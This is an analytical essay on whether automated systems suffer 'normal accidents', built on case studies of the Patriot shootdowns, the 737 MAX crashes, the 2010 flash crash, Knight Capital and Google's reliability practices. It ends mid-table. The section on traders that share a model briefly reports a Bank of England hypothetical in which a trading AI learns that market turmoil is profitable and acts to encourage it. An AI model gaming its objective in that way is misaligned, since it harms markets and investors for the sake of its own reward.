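Predictions about AI accidents are harder to check than the Y2K predictions, because nobody knows what will fail or when. According to a commentary from the Manhattan Institute, the Y2K forecasters deserve credit for a story "specific enough to be proved wrong". A forecast that AI will eventually cause a normal accident sets no date by which the accident must happen, so it can't be proved wrong in the same way.

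AI failures have no known date, which also changes which precautions are practical. A company can put extra staff on duty for one night, but if an AI system might fail at any time, the company has to pay for spare staff and a manual alternative indefinitely. Waiting to fix a system until it fails is also riskier with AI. A programmer can see that a bill dated 1900 is wrong and knows what to correct, but a language model's bad decision may look like any other, and retraining the model to correct it may change its behavior elsewhere.

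Someone who expects such accidents could still make a testable prediction. For example, they could predict how many companies that process payments with the same foundation model will make the same error on the same day within three years, with separate figures for companies that can switch to manual processing and companies that cannot. If the companies that cannot switch had no more trouble than those that can, the forecaster could not credit the ability to switch with preventing accidents.

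## Accident investigations: the Patriot missile and the Boeing 737 MAX

Few forecasts are as easy to check as those about Y2K, so most evidence about automation failures comes from accident investigations. Two well-documented cases are the US Army's Patriot air-defense system, which attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Investigators reconstructed much of what happened, but it is harder to decide whether these were system accidents or component failure accidents, because that depends on what somebody could have foreseen.

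### The Patriot shootdowns

On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing the pilot. These incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

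Scharre expects accidents with autonomous weapons in general, and he regards the shootdowns as normal accidents, caused by a complex system and operators who trusted it too much. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that the important mistakes came years earlier, when the Army bought the software. The contractor, Raytheon, settled the requirements first, then designed, built and tested the system. Soldiers tried it near the end, when changes were expensive. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

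Both of Perrow's conditions were present. The Patriot's upgraded software was hard for operators to follow, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. But the failures behind that shootdown were not very surprising. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and a Pentagon task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed this. Scharre himself notes that testers had found the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it.

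The F/A-18C shootdown fits Scharre's reading better. When Patriot radars placed close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist, even if each radar was working normally. Ding accepts that this interaction was fairly unpredictable and would have been hard to find during development. The Tornado case therefore looks like a component failure accident in a tightly coupled system, while the F/A-18C case is closer to a system accident, even though both involved the Patriot.

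Ding's clearest example against Perrow is an earlier Patriot failure. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software made the system less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal", because the cause was well understood and a fix was available.

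The Patriot failure at Dhahran does not seem to have been a normal accident, but advance knowledge of the fault is not a good reason to exclude it. An engineer had also warned in writing of the operators' error at Three Mile Island, so the same reason would exclude Perrow's original example. A better reason is that a single fault explains the Dhahran failure, and anyone who knew how long the computer had been running could have predicted the effect.

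Ding wants armed forces to develop software in short cycles with constant advice from users. His evidence that this works is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit whose planning tool scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the tool struggled with the number of flights, engineers repaired it within 12 hours with users' help. The repair shows how quickly such a team can respond, but the evacuation was a single 17-day operation. Ding also acknowledges that a failure of the tool, which might have forced a plane to land in the wrong country, would have had different consequences from a failure in a weapon.

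Ding's theory is also more compatible with Perrow's than his criticism suggests. He grants that bad purchasing may be why militaries end up with complex, tightly coupled weapons. If so, changing how they buy software could prevent some normal accidents, but only by producing weapons that are simpler or leave more time to intervene.

### How the 737 MAX's software worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the plane met the oncoming air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. If this angle is too steep, the wings lose lift, or stall. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

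The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted and the sensor's reading passed a threshold. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

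Boeing first designed MCAS for faster flight. In March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, and the final version could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The flight manual and pilot training did not mention MCAS.

### Lion Air flight 610

A replacement sensor on the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On October 28, 2018, a crew flew the plane to Jakarta with this fault. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. When the crew noticed that the plane kept lowering its own nose, the captain moved two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. He turned the motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again and the crew trimmed the plane manually for the rest of the flight.

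The captain's maintenance report listed three problems but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. According to FlightGlobal, he thought the stick shaker was a symptom of the other problems. The crew had also returned the switches to their normal position, which removed another clue for the engineers.

A different crew took off in the same plane the next morning and got the same warnings. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for their altitude. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose. It stopped for almost two minutes while the crew had the flaps extended again, then lowered the nose more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when their corrections were too small. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all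 189 people aboard.

The crew had several minutes, enough time to use two switches if they had known what was wrong. Complexity therefore contributed more to this accident than tight coupling did. The previous crew had found a way to deal with the fault, but nobody had passed it on.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, 2018, directing pilots to existing procedures for a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency order the next day. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

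Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) gives the sequence in the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. Several systems used the left sensor, and the bad reading affected all of them:

| System | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|
| Stall warning | The captain's stick shaker ran until near the end |
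| Airspeed and altitude displays | The captain's readings were lower than the first officer's |
| Autopilot | It aimed for a falsely high speed and lowered the nose to reach it |
| Yaw damper, which reduces swaying | The plane probably swayed and rolled slightly as a result |
| MCAS | It gave four nose-down commands |

The autopilot switched itself off after 32 seconds. MCAS acted soon afterwards, and the captain pulled on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force. Thirteen seconds after MCAS acted a second time, the first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches then stopped the third MCAS command from moving the stabilizer.

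But the nose was still too low, and without the electric motor the pilots could correct this only by hand. The engines remained near takeoff power, and an overspeed warning began to sound. The first officer tried to trim manually and said it was not working. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim moved again, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. They made two short corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS acted for the last time, and the plane dived even though the pilots were pulling with up to 110 pounds of force.

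This crew identified the right switches within two minutes of takeoff and still crashed. Whatever they should have done differently, the correct response involved more than using those switches. Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but also removed the easiest way to undo its changes, and the rising speed probably made the manual method harder.

### What Boeing tested

Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might move the stabilizer when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognize the movement quickly and follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing expected pilots to react within three seconds (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

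Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker or conflicting airspeed or altitude readings. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered unintended MCAS operation up to its maximum authority, while the Indonesian investigators, as Creedy reports, found that nobody had tested the full 2.5 degrees.

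The FAA approved the assessment, and Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's own guidance. When the NTSB issued seven recommendations, it noted that the guidance did not clearly specify how manufacturers should allow for several alarms at once. According to The Phnom Penh Post, an earlier review by international regulators had found that the FAA lacked the staff and expertise to evaluate MCAS fully.

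### One sensor or many interactions

Part of each crash was a single-point failure, in which one fault is enough to cause harm. A sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. An engineer could have traced that sequence on paper. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, it would probably not have acted on either flight. After the crashes, Boeing (2019) announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once on a false reading, and could always be overpowered by pilots using the control column.

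The pilots' failure to recover needs an explanation beyond the single-point failure. Boeing's test pilots had evidently coped with unwanted stabilizer movement when nothing else was wrong. The accident crews also faced a stall warning, conflicting displays and, on the Lion Air flight, frequent calls from air traffic control. All the false warnings came from one sensor, but they looked like several unrelated problems. This is what Perrow meant by a common-mode connection. The pilots had to infer the real fault from its symptoms, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

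The crashes therefore had the features of a system accident for the pilots but not for the designers, who could have produced most of the alarms together in a simulator session with a single faulty sensor. Perrow also excluded disasters caused by large, avoidable mistakes, and leaving the sensor fault out of the test was probably one. The 737 MAX is good evidence that interacting alarms can overwhelm trained operators, but not that such accidents are unavoidable.

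### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Perrow's theory starts from the wrong idea of an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can happen when every part works as specified. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent even though neither its legs nor its software malfunctioned. When the legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal. The programmers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early.

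Backups would not have helped, because a second copy of the software would have done the same thing. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove hazards, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or limit the damage, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

Leveson's method for finding unsafe interactions is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers at Google, among others, have applied to software. An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each process, what commands they give and what information they receive. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For MCAS, the result might look like this:

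| How a command can be unsafe | Example for MCAS |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The nose stays up as the plane approaches a stall |
| Given when not needed | The nose goes down during a normal climb |
| Given at the wrong time | The nose goes down again just after the pilots correct it |
| Too long or too short | The stabilizer moves further than the pilots can counter |

Finally, the analyst asks how each case could arise, including what the person in control might wrongly believe or what incorrect information the controlling software might use. A false sensor reading would be an obvious cause of the second case. The analyst does not have to estimate how likely a fault is. This is useful for software, which does not wear out at random as a valve does.

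Such a table is easy to fill in after two crashes. Boeing had already listed unwanted MCAS movement as a hazard but wrongly assumed that pilots would recognize the problem, so a longer list of hazards would not have been enough. STPA would have prompted an analyst to ask what the pilots would believe while the stick shaker was running, but Boeing would still have had to test the answer and act on it.

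### How Perrow might reply

Perrow defined failure more broadly than Leveson's criticism suggests. He counted faults in design and procedures as well as broken equipment, so he could call the Mars Polar Lander's software requirement a design failure. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, although Leveson's version makes it clearer where engineers should look.

His stronger reply would be that a solution engineers know about will not prevent an accident if their employer decides against it. Perrow observed that designers often accept complexity and tight coupling because they save money. Dulac and colleagues agree that such designs are often more efficient, and say that choosing a safer one is a decision about how much risk to accept.

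Perrow could also repeat his point about Three Mile Island, that the important warning may be lost among many others. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar situation at NASA, where more than 3,000 waivers allowed the space shuttle to fly with unresolved problems. If an analysis produces thousands of possible hazards, somebody still has to choose among them.

These replies explain why accidents may continue, but they don't show that any particular system must have an accident. The revised MCAS does the same job with fewer dangerous interactions, so at least some complexity is avoidable. Leveson is right that engineers can often design out such interactions. Perrow's pessimism is more convincing as a prediction about organizations that find safer designs too expensive or discover a dangerous interaction too late.

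### System-safety lessons for AI

In July 2026, Joshua Kroll and three co-authors applied this kind of safety research to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test. They list six lessons they think AI developers have not learned, including the effects of commercial incentives, constant rushing and a reluctance to report bad news.

The most relevant lesson is that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe. Developers often treat a good score on a test for bias or harmful output as proof that a product is safe, but the test evaluates only the model. Kroll and his co-authors use the 737 MAX to illustrate the influence of incentives. They write that Boeing told regulators a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. A company that moves an AI model from one product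 to another could make the same mistake.

One of their AI examples closely resembles the Mars Polar Lander. A healthcare program was supposed to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and its developers used past spending on each patient as a measure of sickness. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. It could have predicted spending perfectly and still caused this harm, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing for it to predict.

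Kroll and his co-authors also warn against relying on a person to catch the system's errors. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the hospital may blame the nurse who failed to notice, just as Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. Kroll and his co-authors recommend giving critics inside a company access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Appointing someone to disagree is not enough, since experiments have found that staged dissent has little effect.

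This is sensible advice, but the disasters they cite do not show how much it would help. They write that before disasters like Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, people knew the risks and did not act. If that is usually true, better organizations could prevent most such accidents, and few are normal accidents. But nearly every large organization has had somebody warn about something, including organizations that never have a disaster.

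### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Investigations are strongest on the sequence of events. Flight recorders show to the second when MCAS acted and how hard the pilots pulled on the controls, but the data don't establish which cause mattered most, and official bodies with the same data disagreed about it. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, Ethiopia's report gives MCAS as the single most probable cause and lists ten contributing factors, all connected with MCAS and Boeing. BEA, the French agency that read the recorders, also lists a damaged sensor and inappropriate crew actions in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

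The NTSB objected that something, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane, and that airlines had received information about MCAS four months before the crash. Ethiopia's final report left out these comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. Each country had an interest in the outcome, since Boeing is American and the Ethiopian state owns the airline. Indonesia's investigators did not rank the causes of the Lion Air crash. They listed nine contributing factors, covering design, certification, repair, record-keeping and the crew, and said the order was chronological (Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives).

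An investigation's findings also depend on what the investigators examine. Ding counted the names in the US military's 153-page report on the *Vincennes*, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain appears more than 70 times, and the company that developed the ship's combat system does not appear at all. Officers usually run these inquiries, and they tend to avoid questioning their superiors' purchasing decisions.

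Evidence collected before an accident is more trustworthy. US government auditors reporting on the *Vincennes*'s combat system finished their interviews four months before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced what people told them. They found a long list of weaknesses in how the Navy had tested the system. But the auditors also examined five other weapon systems, and a fair test would be to check whether the most poorly tested systems later had the most accidents.

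Ding chose three American accidents that others had used to illustrate normal accidents or high-reliability theory, and added one success. This selection is a good way to show that the older theories missed something, but it is limited because it leaves out systems that the armed forces bought in the same old-fashioned way and used without trouble.

The pilots on the Lion Air flight of October 28 coped with a fault that later killed others. Such cases are rarely recorded, and investigators studied this one closely only because the same plane crashed the next day. A better comparison would include every flight on which an angle-of-attack sensor failed. Older 737s had stick shakers and airspeed displays but no MCAS, so their crews' experience could help show how much of the danger came from MCAS and how much from the confusing alarms.

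## Reconstructions of sudden crashes in automated markets

Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can compare a crash with normal trading. Aviation investigators rarely have such a comparison. Two especially well-documented American failures are the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which affected the whole stock market, and a 2012 software error that ruined one trading firm, Knight Capital.

### The flash crash

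The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the joint findings that the two agencies' staffs released on September 30, 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary, which describes two crises, one in a futures contract and one in individual stocks.

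The contract was the E-mini, which traders use to bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had shrunk by 55 percent since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The last time it sold that many, it traded partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time, and the sale took more than five hours. This time it used a program that factored in only volume, and the sale took 20 minutes.

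The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute:

sales in the next minute = 0.09 × total volume in the last minute

If the market traded 50,000 contracts, the program would sell 4,500. If volume doubled, it would sell 9,000, even if the extra trading came from firms passing the same contracts back and forth.

The first buyers of the E-mini futures were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and seldom hold much for long, and other short-term dealers. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the falling E-mini and sold shares, which spread the decline to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts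 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Over roughly the same period, the E-mini fell 1.7 percent, and the waiting buy orders dropped below 1 percent of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The stock market got worse, however. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Their staff had to decide whether the data were wrong, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew, leaving only placeholder quotes that nobody expected to trade at, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. SIFMA (2020), a securities industry association, estimates that the crash briefly erased about $1 trillion in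 market value.

### Disputes about the cause

The Chicago exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund's order, which made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent while the fund's program was running. But volume is a poor guide to an order's effect when traders keep reselling the same contracts. According to the regulators, investors and firms other than short-term dealers sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while similar buyers took only about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 of those contracts. Without it, buying would have slightly exceeded selling if everyone else had behaved the same way.

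Still, the order cannot be the whole explanation, because the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by 2:51, mostly while prices were recovering from the crash.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini account to compare May 6 with the three days before it. High-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as before, while slower dealers changed their behavior. Together, these dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders' unchanged pattern is good evidence that their programs did not malfunction, but the programs could still have made the crash worse, because trading that is harmless on a calm day can do damage when there are few other buyers.

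Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a different paper with the same main title, attribute the crash to a breakdown in arbitrage. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in its own market, and the price drops sharply. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. That order is consistent with the arbitrage explanation, although arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because they saw trouble coming. An article from the CFA Institute also links the most extreme price moves to the division of trading among many venues.

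Other theories concern information. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes research that found that, before the crash, dealers faced a growing risk of trading with people who knew more than they did. It also describes a theory of a feedback loop in which prices become less informative, so dealers trade less, which makes prices even less informative.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading. He denied wrongdoing but pleaded guilty the following year. In *Spoofing*, MacKenzie (2015) observed that the practice was quite common. Since it also occurred on days without a crash, it was at most one contributor.

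### Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that was supposed to replace Power Peg and used the same on switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

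On August 1, customers' orders turned on the new software on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which turned on Power Peg there too.

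Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it bought and shares it owed. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately.

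### Which was a system accident?

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies Perrow's theory to automated markets and concludes that they are prone to both kinds of disaster. But the two cases fit the theory in different ways.

Knight's engineers faced something much like Three Mile Island, because an old change, a reused switch and a missed server combined, and their repair made things worse. But once Power Peg was running without its counter, the result was predictable. The SEC thought a second technician's check could have prevented the event. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on Kitchen Soap, a blog about running large websites, warns that the SEC's order cannot serve as a proper post-mortem. This is fair, because a list of missing controls does not explain why they seemed unnecessary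 beforehand. Even so, Knight left an unused and untested program connected to a live market, the sort of large, avoidable mistake that Perrow excluded from normal accidents.

The flash crash is the better example of a system accident. The fund's program followed its instructions, high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern, and firms' automatic pauses worked as designed. The damage came from the combination, which nobody could see in full at the time. But hardly anything failed in the ordinary sense, so the case also fits Leveson's account of accidents in which nothing breaks. Perrow, though, would probably have called a program that ignores price a design failure.

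Perrow applied the term "normal accident" to finance more strictly than some of his followers. Min and Borch point out that he denied the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, because he blamed it on financiers' wrongdoing.

The Knight case also shows that a serious failure at one firm does not always bring down the market. Knight's orders made up more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 percent, but the market as a whole did not crash.

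### Pauses as slack

A circuit breaker loosens coupling by giving people and programs time to respond. During the five-second pause on May 6, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them until it reopened with an auction. This gave buyers time to return before another sale pushed the price lower. Prices began to recover immediately afterwards, although we cannot tell from one episode what would have happened without the pause.

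The older market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day because prices did not fall far enough. Regulators and exchanges have since added or revised several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause, already in place in 2010 | Automatic sell or buy orders would move the price more than 6 index points | Trades stop for 5 seconds |
| Single-stock pause, from June 2010 | Price moves 10 percent in five minutes | Trades in that stock stop for five minutes |
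| Limit up–limit down, from 2013 | A large company's share reaches a limit, usually 5 percent from its recent average price | No trades beyond the limit, and a five-minute stop if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide breaker, revised in 2013 | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day | A 15-minute stop at the first two levels, and closure for the day at the third |

In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their automated orders. Knight's chief executive signed a certification under this rule five months before the firm's collapse. In its reviews, Knight had confirmed that its existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

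European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their algorithms and set trading limits. The firms Min and Borch interviewed typically had "kill switches" that cancel all their outstanding orders when markets are under stress. This protects each firm, but if many firms use their switches at once, other traders have nobody to trade with. Min and Borch conclude that good safety practices inside firms can make the market less stable. The second crisis on May 6 supports this conclusion, since firms that paused trading separately took buyers out of the market when they were most needed. When an exchange pauses trading, it avoids this problem by stopping buyers and sellers together.

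### August 24, 2015

Infoproc (2011), a blog, quotes an essay in which Donald MacKenzie applied Perrow's theory to share trading. He warned that attempts to prevent another flash crash might have unintended consequences, as the trading pauses introduced for that purpose did in 2015.

On August 24, 2015, the E-mini fell by its 5 percent limit before the stock market opened and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. According to an SEC staff note reposted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 then opened 5.2 percent below its previous close. More than a thousand pauses in individual securities followed that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold many stocks but trade like a single share.

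Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its stocks by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when some of the stocks had not opened or the fund itself had stopped trading. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their stocks. The limits could also interrupt a recovery, because a fund that had opened much too low might hit its upper limit as it rose.

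Each pause gave traders time to think about one security but took away a price they needed for others. Perrow's objection to safety devices applies well here, but the fault was at least partly repairable. Exchanges later agreed that other exchanges would not resume trading in a paused security until its main exchange reopened it. If orders are too unbalanced to produce a reasonable opening price, the main exchange now extends the pause and gradually widens the range of prices it will accept.

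The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020. Prices were falling because of the pandemic, so those days provide little evidence of how well the breaker would contain a crash caused by software.

### Traders that share a model

Most of the programs in these cases followed fixed instructions. Min and Borch, whose research included 189 interviews, found that most trading algorithms still did. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm whose machine-learning system generates its own strategies.

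In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, especially if they relied on a few models or the same data. It also suggested that a trading system might learn that turmoil was profitable and act to encourage it. Both scenarios were hypothetical. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were only beginning to monitor firms' use of AI and lacked comparable data.

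A simulation can show what happens when, say, half the traders in an artificial market use the same model, but not how many real traders do so or whether they would follow its advice unchanged. To observe the danger directly, regulators would need to know which firms were using which model when a price moved, and whether firms using the same model traded more alike than others.

The cause of a sudden price swing may remain unclear even with good records. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (2022) cites the official inquiry into October 15, 2014, when US government bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes. Investigators had data on individual participants but found no clear single cause.

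### What markets have that other systems lack

So far, flash crashes have done much less harm than ordinary financial crises. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* (2022) argues that prices rebound within minutes because people know that the crash was caused by algorithms rather than bad economic news. This explanation is too simple for the crash of May 6, 2010, when some traders stayed out of the market because they did not know the cause. But they could check the news and their data, and the companies whose shares had fallen to a penny were still worth what they had been that morning.

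Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those shortly before the crash. This remedy was crude, because someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back but someone who sold it for $17 did not. The prospect of cancellation discouraged buyers during the crash, because a firm that bought a share and resold it risked having only one of the two trades cancelled.

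Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a hypothetical event like a flash crash across all networked systems. In its fictional example, AI agents respond to a cloud outage by moving work elsewhere, other companies' agents mistake the traffic for an attack, and power companies' agents start blackouts. The comparison with markets is useful for the first part of such a sequence, in which each program reacts sensibly to what the others just did.

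Market crashes are less useful for judging the damage. Cloud companies, power companies and hospitals have no common exchange that could stop all their agents for five seconds, and stopping a power supply may itself be the accident. A blackout also can't be cancelled afterwards, as trades can. Scharre's "flash war" could not be paused or reversed either. A group of agents that only books deliveries or approves refunds is closer to a market, since its owner can hold each action for a few minutes and reverse many of the mistakes.

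## The operating record of large software systems

Companies that run large software services can often reverse a mistake, much as an exchange can cancel a bad trade. They also get plenty of practice at handling failures, because something in their services is nearly always failing. Site reliability engineering, which began at Google, means running such services on the assumption that they will fail. Google's *Postmortem Culture* calls outages "inevitable given our scale and velocity of change". Perrow might have written the same, but Google responds by trying to keep failures small and short.

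### Five practices

An error budget is the amount of failure a company will accept from a service over a set period. A target of 99.9 percent availability leaves 0.1 percent for failure, which Google's *Availability Table* lists as 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is almost always working. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop and engineers work on reliability.

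Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why the company does not aim for 100 percent availability. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99 or 99.999 percent of the time, and each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth 0.09 percent of that, or $900, so the company should do the work only if it costs less. This reasoning suits advertising, where a failed request loses the company a little revenue, but it is a poor guide when failures hurt people outside the company.

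Most of Google's outages start with a change Google made. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New software triggered 37 percent of the outages and new settings 31 percent, while hardware triggered 2 percent. The company assumes that any release may contain bugs, as Hilton explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017).

Engineers therefore try a change on a small share of traffic first. If a faulty version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives 5 percent of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how software can compare the new version's error rate with the old one's and automatically restore the old version if the gap is too large. Manual reversal can also be quick, as when one Google engineer ended an outage of a critical service after four minutes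 by undoing a release.

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that a service can handle the rest. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second. At 11,000, its servers start to crash, and each crash sends more work to the others. Reducing traffic to 9,000 almost certainly won't stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover. Refusing the extra requests at the start would have prevented the crashes, but the limit on requests has to be set correctly. During an outage on August 26, 2026, the limits at GitHub, which stores and runs code for software developers, were about 10 percent too high to protect an overloaded database, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident*.

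The fifth practice is the blameless review. After an outage, engineers record what happened. They assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Google credits these reviews with reducing outages but gives no figures.

| Practice | Complexity | Coupling | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Slows the addition of features when failures are frequent | Little direct effect | Limits the usual total, but not the worst single outage |
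| Gradual release | Adds a second version running beside the first | Loosens it, because most users get the change later | Confines many faults to a few users |
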